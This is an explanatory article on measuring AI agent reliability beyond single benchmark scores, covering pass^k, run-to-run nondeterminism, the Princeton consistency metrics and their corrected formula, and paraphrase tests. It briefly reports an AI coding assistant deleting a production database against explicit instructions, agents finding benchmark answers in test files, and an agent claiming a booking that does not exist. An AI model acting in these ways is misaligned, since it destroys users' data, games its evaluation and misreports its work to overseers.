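# Stress Testing AI Agents: Repeated-Run and Perturbation Tests Compared with Single-Number Benchmarks

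## What a headline agent score measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a web browser, a database or a code runner. Developers and researchers usually compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed grading method, and usually report one score per agent, the share of tasks it completed. This headline score determines leaderboard rankings and appears in most papers and announcements about new models. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed additional tests that repeat the same task many times, reword the request, or make the tools fail on purpose.

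### From a customer's request to a score

A language model on its own has no memory between calls and cannot act. The software around it, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, supplies the tools and runs a loop in which the model reads the current state and picks an action, the harness carries it out, and the model reads the result. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, therefore define an agent as the model and the harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, takes the same view and supplies most of the other terms used here. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A run is one attempt at a task (Anthropic's word is "trial"). A grader is the logic that scores the run. Graders often check the results of the agent's actions instead of its final message, because an agent can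 say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) imitates customer service at an online shop and an airline. In one of the shop tasks, a second language model plays a customer named Mei Davis. According to its instructions, which the agent never sees, she wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can have only the return or the exchange, she will take whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also in debt and sad, and she keeps her replies very brief.

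The agent starts with the shop's written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the shop's database. It has to find out what the customer wants, find the order, and notice that the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. It then has to calculate that the return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both figures, and call the return tool with the right order number, item number and credit card. The run ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions.

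The grader makes two checks. The final database must match the single correct one, so the return has to be the only change, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the grade is their product. An agent that returns the bottle correctly but forgets to mention $41.64 gets 0, the same as an agent that refunds the wrong item. The grade can also be too high. Yao and colleagues point out that a run can earn a 1 even if the agent broke the policy by never asking the customer to confirm the return.

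The grade then enters an average in two steps, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs at a task, its estimated pass rate on that task is c/n. The headline score is the mean of these rates over all T tasks:

headline score = (c₁/n + c₂/n + … + c_T/n) / T

Mei Davis's request is one of 115 shop tasks, so it contributes less than one percentage point to the overall score. GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, averaged 61.2% on the shop tasks, with at least three runs of each. However, evaluators usually run each task only once, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). This makes every c either 0 or 1 and leaves the pass rate on any one task almost unknown.

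The score belongs to a model and a scaffold together, so it also depends on how they are set up. Wiedmann and colleagues gave a coding agent four scientific tasks and varied what they told it, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly they asked it to check its answer, how long it had, and which of three model sizes it used. They ran each of the 432 configurations per task five times. The information given to the agent affected results more than either the time limit or the size of the model. In 42% of cases, repeating a run with the same agent, task and settings changed whether the agent finished at all. Some of those runs presumably ended just inside or just outside the time limit, which ranged from 5 to 20 minutes.

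### Why two runs of the same task differ

The most familiar cause is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a setting called temperature controls how the next one is chosen. Above zero, the software draws a token at random, favouring the likelier ones; at zero it always takes the likeliest. A different token may change only the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but an agent's scaffold turns the text into an action and the model reads the result before its next step, so a small difference can grow. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a support agent that receives the same customer message on three occasions. It asks a clarifying question on one, looks up the account on another, and recommends passing the case to a human on the third.

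In practice, this variation persists even when the temperature is set to zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order of additions inside the model. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

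*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines, shows how much a model's answers can vary when the same request is repeated. The lab sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to an open model at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the server's arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test, this change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

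Hardware also affects scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a small reasoning model on a mathematics contest under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, with the model always choosing the most likely token. Its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% at the 16-bit precision known as BF16, but it hardly varied at 32-bit precision. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still starts from the observation that the same prompt can produce different text when it is run alone than when it is run in a batch.

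An agent's tools and environment add variation that no model setting can remove. Web pages change, databases gain rows, and services time out. τ-bench avoids most of this variation because its tools are simple programs that always respond the same way to the same call. However, Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature zero and the simulated customer at temperature one, so the customer phrases the same request a little differently on each run.

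Bjarnason and colleagues measured the combined effect of these causes on coding agents' scores. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues whose solutions automated tests can check, and ran the whole benchmark ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation, and one agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting. Two runs of the same agent on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions. The three models were open-weight and much weaker than today's best, so the exact ranges may not apply to stronger agents.

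### What the average hides

Averaging over more runs gives a steadier headline score. It does nothing about the information that an average throws away.

An agent that scores 60% may solve the same six tasks in ten on every run and always fail the other four, or it may have a 60% chance of solving each task. In the first case, an operator can identify the tasks it fails and leave them to people. In the second, the operator has to check its work on every task. Real agents come close to each of these patterns. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, never fully solved six, and had mixed results on two. *AgentLens* (2026) tested GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because it was expected to be inconsistent, five times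 on 32 test cases. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on 16.

The benchmarks differ, so the contrast is weak evidence that stronger models fail more consistently. In *AgentLens*, half of GLM-5.1's cases were unstable, but its overall quality index hardly changed from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, because successes and failures on separate tasks cancelled out. A stable headline score therefore doesn't show that an agent will perform consistently on a given task. A single good result is even weaker evidence of consistency. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, two models had the same best score of 0.80 on one task, but one of them could not reproduce it.

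A mean score over fixed tasks also doesn't show whether an agent's success depends on how a request is worded, since a benchmark normally states each request in one way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a travel agent that books the right flight for a customer who asks to leave on "Friday morning" but the wrong one for a customer who writes "Friday AM". If the benchmark contains only one of those phrasings, the score won't reflect the difference.

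The mean also doesn't show whether the agent gives any warning when it is likely to be wrong. In an example from the same paper, a software team lets a code-reviewing agent block changes whenever it reports confidence above 85%. The team later finds that warnings issued at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, after the agent has already blocked dozens of sound changes. An agent with the same success rate but accurate confidence figures would have been far more useful, because the team could have sent the cases it was unsure about to a person.

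Finally, an average score counts every failure equally, regardless of the harm it does. Two file-management agents might both complete 80% of their tasks, even if one sometimes misnames a folder and the other sometimes permanently deletes documents. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

### The Princeton proposal

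Rabanser, Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and three colleagues at Princeton University have made the fullest proposal for measuring what an average score leaves out. They released a draft in February 2026 and the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that summer. *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the draft by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, starts from the everyday idea of a reliable coworker, someone who gets the same thing right today and tomorrow, copes when conditions are imperfect, admits when unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix. The paper itself turns these traits into four dimensions and twelve metrics. The dimensions come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long assessed them separately from average performance.

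| Dimension | Question | Test in the study | Precedent in engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way under the same conditions? | Run each task five times; compare results, actions and costs | US aviation rules require flight-critical software to execute deterministically |
| Robustness | Does performance hold up when conditions change? | Reword each task five ways; make tools fail with probability 0.2; alter data formats and tool interfaces | Manufacturers test aircraft sensors under extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration |
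| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | Ask the agent for its confidence after each task | Nuclear regulators model thousands of possible reactor failures in advance |
| Safety | How serious are the failures? | Have a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours |

In this study, "safety" means only that harm is bounded when something goes wrong, and the study does not cover deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that the engineering analogy is limited. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, which requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known pattern of demands, and boundaries on the conditions of use. General-purpose agents so far have none of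 these, so the twelve metrics describe behaviour in particular tests and cannot be used to certify an agent the way a regulator certifies an aircraft.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. People typically score above 90% on the first, GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. An agent may have to search the web, read a spreadsheet or run code before it gives a short answer, which the grader compares with the correct one. The study used 165 GAIA tasks at three levels of difficulty. It also used 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of the second benchmark, τ-bench, leaving out the rest because other researchers had found errors in them. The team used one scaffold per benchmark and set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Reasoning models, which do not offer that control, ran on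 their default settings.

Several of these choices limit how far the figures generalize, including the overall finding that reliability rose much less than accuracy. With 26 tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points. Because each benchmark used one scaffold, each profile describes a particular pairing of model and software, and experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that another set-up could change it considerably. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the setting that gives the best accuracy. Data from Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that a temperature of zero can also change how capable an agent is without making its score steadier. One of their coding agents fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when they lowered the temperature from one to zero, while its spread between runs stayed the same.

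The concern has a longer history. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recounts that researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, showed in 2018 that variation between runs made reported improvements hard to interpret. In 2022, HELM, an evaluation of text models, included robustness and calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) among its seven metrics. τ-bench brought repeated runs to agent testing in 2024 with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs.

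Rabanser and colleagues ask evaluators to report reliability "alongside accuracy, not instead of it". A company that wants an agent to handle refunds unattended might prefer a reliability measure as the headline score, since it may care more about whether the agent succeeds every time than about its average, and leaderboards usually sort by one column. Whether reliability tests should accompany the headline score or one of them should replace it remains an open question.

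## Repeated runs: does the agent succeed every time?

An evaluator can summarize repeated runs of a task with three metrics. Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, and its average over all tasks is the usual headline score. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed. All three are equal when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

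Pass@k comes from code generation. A program can write ten solutions, run automated tests on each and keep one that passes, so one success in ten is enough. A customer-service agent usually gets one attempt per customer, and an airline that receives the same refund request from hundreds of passengers wants the right answer every time. Yao and colleagues devised pass^k for this kind of work.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

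If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, Yao and colleagues estimate the two probabilities as follows:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. The evaluator computes the estimate for each task and then averages over tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six runs, so its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. Every set of four contains at least three successes, so pass@4, the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds, is 100%. Only five of the sets exclude the failed run, so pass^4, the chance that all four runs succeed, is 5/15, or 33%.

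Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average. Here it gives (5/6)^4, or 48%, which would be correct if 5/6 were the agent's true success rate on the task. But 5/6 is only an estimate from six runs, and overestimates of the rate raise the fourth power by more than equal underestimates lower it. The calculation is equivalent to drawing four runs with replacement, so it can count the same success several times. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 50%, its true pass^4 is 6.25%. Over many batches of six runs, the fourth-power estimate would average 13%, while the counting formula would average exactly 6.25%.

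The counting formula is right on average but very coarse for any one task. With six runs, its estimate of pass^4 can only be 0%, 7%, 33% or 100%, so it is informative only when averaged over many tasks.

### Two agents that both score 60%

Two agents with the same 60% benchmark score can have very different pass^k scores. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks has a pass^5 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance on every task has a pass^5 of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The order reverses on pass@5, which is 60% for the first agent and 99% for the second. The second agent will solve almost any task if someone lets it try five times and can recognize a correct result.

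These two agents are the extremes of pass^5 for a fixed headline score. Pass^5 is the average of the tasks' success rates, each raised to the fifth power. That average is lowest when every task has the same success rate and highest when every rate is either 0% or 100%. So an agent with a headline score of 60% can have a pass^5 anywhere from 8% to 60%.

Real agents fall in between. METR is a research organization that tests AI agents on software tasks. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR calls this length the agent's time horizon. On tasks of roughly that length (90 minutes to three hours), GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the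 rest.

METR usually runs each task six times. Over six runs, that split corresponds to a pass^6 of about 33% and a pass@6 of about 67%. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every task, the figures would have been about 2% and 98%. Much of its 50% success rate therefore reflected which tasks it could do, and a smaller part reflected chance variation between runs. However, GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it passed in every run, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass all six runs more than half the time.

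### Results on τ-bench and its successors

GPT-4o averaged 61.2% on τ-bench's online-shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight runs, was below 25%. That is still far above the worst case for this average, about 2%, which it would have scored if all the tasks had been equally hard for it. There must have been some tasks that GPT-4o solved almost every time.

Today's strongest models do much better on those tasks. Sierra, the customer-service software company behind τ-bench, has since added harder ones. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 banking tasks in which the agent has to search 698 internal documents for the rules and for the names of some of its own tools. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and also raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, so an agent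 that handles the requests in the order the customer makes them can fail.

The best average at launch in March 2026 was 25.5%, achieved by GPT-5.2 with a command line for searching the documents. In a later post, *τ-knowledge*, Sierra reports that this agent's pass^4 was 9.3% and that GPT-5.5 has since reached an average of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. The table compares these results with the original one. Its last column shows what pass^k would have been if every task had been equally hard for the agent.

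| Agent and tasks | Pass^1 | Pass^k | Pass^k as a share of pass^1 | Pass^k if all tasks were equally hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, online shop (2024) | 61.2% | below 25% (k = 8) | below 41% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2, banking, command-line search | 25.5% | 9.3% (k = 4) | 36% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.2, banking, search by meaning | 24.7% | 13.4% (k = 4) | 54% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, banking, with the right documents supplied | 39.7% | 26.8% (k = 4) | 68% | 2% |
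| GPT-5.5, banking, free choice of search method | 37.4% | 20.6% (k = 4) | 55% | 2% |

The two GPT-5.2 rows show how pass^k can change a ranking. Command-line search had a slightly higher average score, but search by meaning, which looks for documents whose content resembles the query, had a higher pass^4. A company choosing by average score would have picked the less dependable method. The evidence is weak, though, because the pass^4 scores of 13.4% for search by meaning and 9.3% for command-line search represent only 13 and nine of the 97 tasks.

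How much GPT-5.5 improved also depends on the baseline. Sierra reports that pass^4 more than doubled from 9.3%. Compared with the 13.4% that GPT-5.2 achieved with the other search method, pass^4 rose by about half, and its ratio to the average success rate barely changed, from 54% to 55%. By that comparison, GPT-5.5 solved more tasks but was about as consistent on the ones it could sometimes solve. Sierra also gave GPT-5.5 every search method at once and its highest reasoning setting, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone.

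Averages have risen further since then. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by an independent testing firm, put Qwen3.8 Max first in December 2026 with 51.3%. The leaderboard has no pass^k column, and an average of 51.3% could correspond to a pass^4 anywhere from 7% to 51%. Sierra's recent work doesn't always use pass^k either. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build a customer-service agent and scored the result by its average success, minus a penalty for overspending. Some researchers still report both pass@k and pass^k. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives them for every k from one to four on τ²-bench, the 2025 version.

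Leaving out pass^3, the share of tasks an agent completes on all three runs, matters less when the agent is close to perfect. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated three sets of τ-bench tasks into Japanese, adapted them to Japan and ran each task three times. Claude Fable 5 averaged 99.4% on the phone-support tasks, so its pass^3 was at least about 98%, even if each failure fell on a different task. It averaged 84.5% on the shop tasks, where its pass^3 could have been anywhere from roughly 54% to 84%. *J-tau* reports the standard deviation of the average between runs, which doesn't show whether the same tasks fail each time.

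Pass^k also magnifies faults in the test itself. If the simulated customer misstates its request, even a perfect agent can fail. Two reviewers checked 194 banking conversations for Shi and colleagues and found four with an error serious enough to cause such a failure. At that rate, a flawless agent would fail about 2% of single runs but about 8% of sets of four. The problem was much bigger in the Japanese version. GLM-5.2 failed 63 runs of the shop tasks, and a language model judge attributed 36 of those failures to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. A low pass^k on those tasks would therefore be weak evidence of an unreliable agent.

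Leaving out some runs can also distort the score. According to Yano and colleagues, τ-bench's software treats an empty reply or a badly formed tool call as a technical fault, retries up to three times, and then excludes the run from the score. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted empty and malformed replies as failures, the model's score fell to 28.7%. The change made little difference to strong models' scores. Repeated runs should expose agents that sometimes return nothing, so evaluators who report pass^k need to count those runs.

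### Outcome consistency and its corrected formula

Pass^k falls when an agent cannot do a task at all, and it also falls when the agent can do the task but only some of the time. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a separate number for the second problem. They run each task five times, take the observed success rate p, and compute

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and average the result over tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting from one gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

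Outcome consistency is designed to measure only whether repeated runs agree, so an agent that fails every run of every task scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. A high score alone is therefore not a reason to choose an agent. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online leaderboard for the study, the least accurate of the 15 agents completes 16.7% of its tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on harder questions, probably because they failed them every time.

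Outcome consistency is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with 80% accuracy cannot score below 0.36, even if its failures are spread evenly across all tasks, and one with 16.7% accuracy cannot score below 0.44. Only an agent near 50% accuracy can score close to zero. The lowest score on the tracker, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy.

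The formula in the preprint of February 2026 had an error. Both versions appear below for a task with five runs.

| Successes out of five | Score in the preprint | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

Princeton University's *Methodology* page still showed the old calculation in March 2026. It divided the sample variance of the runs by p(1 − p) and subtracted the result from one. The sample variance, which estimates the spread of a population from a sample, equals p(1 − p) multiplied by n/(n − 1) for n pass-or-fail runs. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, giving a score of −0.25, which the software raised to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five on a task got the same score as one that succeeded three times, and the average over tasks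 was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

Four readers, Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado, independently noticed the mistake. Princeton University's account of the correction attributes it to the sample variance, which was only half of the problem. Even with that fixed, dividing the observed variance by p(1 − p) would have given exactly 1, and so a score of zero, for every mixed task. The corrected formula works because it divides instead by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate.

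The correction can only raise an agent's score on a given set of runs, since tasks with both successes and failures now earn some credit. Rabanser and colleagues still conclude that outcome consistency is low across all models. The final version also added newer models and stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in the test files and online, so comparing the published scores before and after doesn't show the effect of the formula alone.

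The corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. A score of 0.87 means that all five runs agreed on between 80% and 86% of tasks, so even the best agent had mixed results on at least one task in seven. A score of 0.55 means that all five runs agreed on between 30% and 53% of tasks.

The score also depends on the number of runs, so a score from five runs is not comparable with one from ten. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.20 over five runs and 0.10 over ten, although its true consistency is zero, because successes and failures are often unevenly split in a short series of runs. Princeton University's formula is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate a long-run value, which is a reasonable choice.

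### Repeating the same steps at the same cost

An agent can succeed every time and still take different steps on each run. A company can audit or undo an agent's work more easily if the steps are always the same. A trajectory is the sequence of actions in a run, and Rabanser and colleagues measure two kinds of trajectory consistency.

The first measure compares how often each kind of action occurs. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to calculate how far apart each pair of runs is in its proportions of searches, edits, tests and so on. The divergence is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for runs with no kind of action in common. The second measure takes order into account by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. Each score is one minus the average distance.

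Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests on one run, and searches, reads, tests and edits on the next. Both runs contain the same actions in the same proportions, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the four actions, so the second score is 0.5.

All 15 agents on the tracker score higher on proportions (0.77 to 0.90) than on order (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and take it as a sign that agents choose their tools consistently but plan inconsistently. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two scores use different scales, and a change in order lowers only the order score, while an extra action usually lowers both. An agent with a fairly stable plan could therefore still show some gap. It is also unclear how much a different order matters, since this depends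 on the task. It decides the result on the banking task with the dispute and the credit limit, but makes no difference when an agent looks up two independent facts.

Resource consistency measures whether repeated runs use similar amounts of money, time and computation. For each resource, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They average these ratios and convert the average, x, into a score of e^(−x), which is 1 when there is no variation and approaches 0 as variation grows. The tracker's scores run from 0.68 to 0.81, which corresponds to a typical variation of roughly 20% to 40% of the mean. Costs varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench, and for most models they became less predictable as the questions got harder. A business can budget for 40% variation more easily than for the paper's hypothetical data-analysis request, which uses 1,000 tokens in one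 run and 50,000 in an identical one.

Some of this variation has nothing to do with the agent. The resources listed on the Princeton University methodology page include running time and the delay of each model call, which both depend on how busy the provider's servers are. The measure on that page also includes failed runs, but the version in the paper's appendix covers only successful ones. If failed runs count, an agent that gives up early when it is stuck will seem to use resources erratically.

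Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. This is plausible for trajectories. On the tracker, an agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.87 on proportions and 0.75 on order, while the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores 0.79 and 0.63. For outcomes, a simpler explanation is that a weak model can be consistent by failing the same tasks every time. The four most accurate agents on the tracker also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency.

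### When variation is useful

Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas on every run would be nearly useless. An agent that tries different routes may cope better when one is blocked, or find a more efficient one. Variation also helps during training, because a model that always takes the same path is less likely to discover a better one.

Rabanser and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that a consistency score describes behaviour, and that whether more consistency is better depends on the job. A developer running a coding agent in an automatic build system wants identical requests to give identical results, while the developer of a brainstorming tool can give consistency less weight or leave it out. They add that users may prefer to treat trajectory consistency in particular as a diagnostic.

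The reply works for readers who check the individual scores, but less well for those who look only at the overall reliability score. Trajectory consistency has a fixed weight of one ninth in that score by default, so an agent that reaches the right answer by varied routes ranks slightly lower than an equally successful one that always takes the same route.

Variation in outcomes can also be useful if something can check the results. An agent that always fails a programming task has an outcome consistency of 1, while one that succeeds half the time has a consistency of 0. Yet if automated tests can identify a correct program, five attempts by the second agent will produce at least one 97% of the time, and the first agent will never produce one. Pass@k is the right measure for a developer who has such tests. Pass^k suits an operator who has no such check, or whose agent takes actions that cannot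 be tried five times, such as refunds and deletions.

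## Rewording the task: does the same request get the same result?

Running an identical request several times shows how much an agent's results vary by chance. Real customers, though, rarely word a request identically. One writes "cancel my subscription", another writes "end my plan", and both expect the same result. A paraphrase test rewords a task in several ways and compares the agent's success on those versions with its success on the original.

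The idea is older than agent testing. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to test whether language models had learned the method or only memorized the problems. When an agent misreads a request, the error can grow from step to step, just as a chance difference between runs can. Yet most earlier robustness studies of agents varied the system around the model, such as its prompt template or action format, rather than the user's wording, according to *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026).

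### How to run a paraphrase test

To test rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five variants of each task in GAIA and τ-bench. They defined four strengths of rewording, from "mild", which swaps synonyms and changes active sentences to passive ones, to "naturalistic", which imitates how people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Their main results use the naturalistic kind. In one example, a request for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the latest census, became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". On τ-bench, they also told the simulated customer to use the same style throughout.

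The evaluator then has to check that each variant still asks for the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to preserve all the original information, but the only filter they describe removes stray formatting and variants shorter than ten characters. Their own examples suggest this isn't enough. Another variant of the census question mentions that the Eiffel Tower is in France and then asks for the population of Paris, which does two of the agent's reasoning steps for it. A reworded flight booking changes "after 11 AM" to "after 11", leaving the agent to infer that the customer means the morning. An easier variant can hide an agent's sensitivity to wording, while a vaguer one can make the agent fail because the request is missing information.

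Other groups check more strictly. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to check every altered task and reject any that changed the goal or left no way to succeed. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) had two people rate 100 rewritten coding requests, then used a model to judge all the rewrites by the same criteria. The model's ratings matched the human ratings 99% of the time, but it scored only 0.75 on a measure that gives rare categories equal weight, so it was probably worse at spotting the few bad rewrites.

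*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) treats two requests as equivalent if a correct agent would leave the system in the same final state, such as a confirmed reservation in the right passenger's name. A program can grade a run by checking that state, whatever steps the agent took, but someone still has to confirm that the reworded request would lead a correct agent to the same state.

Next, the evaluator runs the agent several times on each version. A single pass on the original and a single failure on the variant prove little, because the agent might also have failed a second run of the original. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) control for this by measuring how similar agents' action sequences are within the original wording, within the variants, and between the two. If wording has no effect, two runs with different wordings should be as similar as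 two runs with the same wording. The same comparison works for passes and failures.

Finally, the evaluator compares accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues use a robustness ratio:

robustness ratio = min(accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% on the original tasks to 72% on the reworded ones scores 0.9. An agent that does better on the reworded tasks scores 1, because the formula caps the ratio at 1. The same formula applies to the tests of broken tools and altered environments.

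### What rewording does to agents

In the Princeton study, most of the 15 models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed, but scores for reworded instructions varied widely. The newest models did only modestly better than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues call the models' greater trouble with rewording counterintuitive, since a timeout seems a more serious obstacle than a casually worded request.

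The comparison depends on how severe each test was, and there is no common scale for comparing the severity of typos and timeouts. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only some of the disruptions that agents meet in practice. A higher rate of tool failures might also have separated the models. Their result shows that these rewordings separated the models better than these tool failures did, but not that wording is the bigger danger.

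Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most of the strongest models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller on τ-bench because a customer-service request leads to a small set of valid tool calls, however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and drift further from the answer with each step. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the τ-bench figures come from only 26 tasks.

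Gupta found a clear drop in success on simple scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original requests and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with altered ones, all on the same 20 tasks. The altered requests also contained irrelevant details and corrections partway through, which can make a request harder, so the drop can't be attributed to wording alone.

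Kim and colleagues studied 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents. About 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with a minor extra such as a link, compared with 7% of the problems in two versions of SWE-bench. About 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal. Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark problems, varying style and information independently, and tested seven models on them.

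Requests that resembled real ones in both style and information lowered success by 6.4 percentage points on average. Style alone had only small effects, which differed between models. Information mattered more. For bug fixes, stating the correct behavior raised success by 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues tried 12 kinds of alteration on Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and web software, removing information from the user's request hurt performance by far the most.

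So a benchmark can overstate how well an agent will serve real users even if the agent handles paraphrases well. A failure on a sparse request counts against the agent's robustness if the agent could have found the missing detail in the code or asked for it. It doesn't count if the request allowed several results and the grader accepts only one, because the sparse request is then a different task from the original.

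Raj and colleagues compared individual results instead of averages. They tested GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2, each in a different scaffold, on coding and tool-calling tasks, which they reworded using paraphrases, translations into another language and back, and irrelevant insertions. Pairs of runs on the same task agreed on pass or fail in roughly 75% to 90% of cases. That range is hard to interpret without knowing how often repeated runs of one wording agree. If an agent had a 90% chance of success on every task, whatever the wording, two runs would agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Their significance test can't separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation between runs, because it tests for perfect agreement and either one is enough to fail it.

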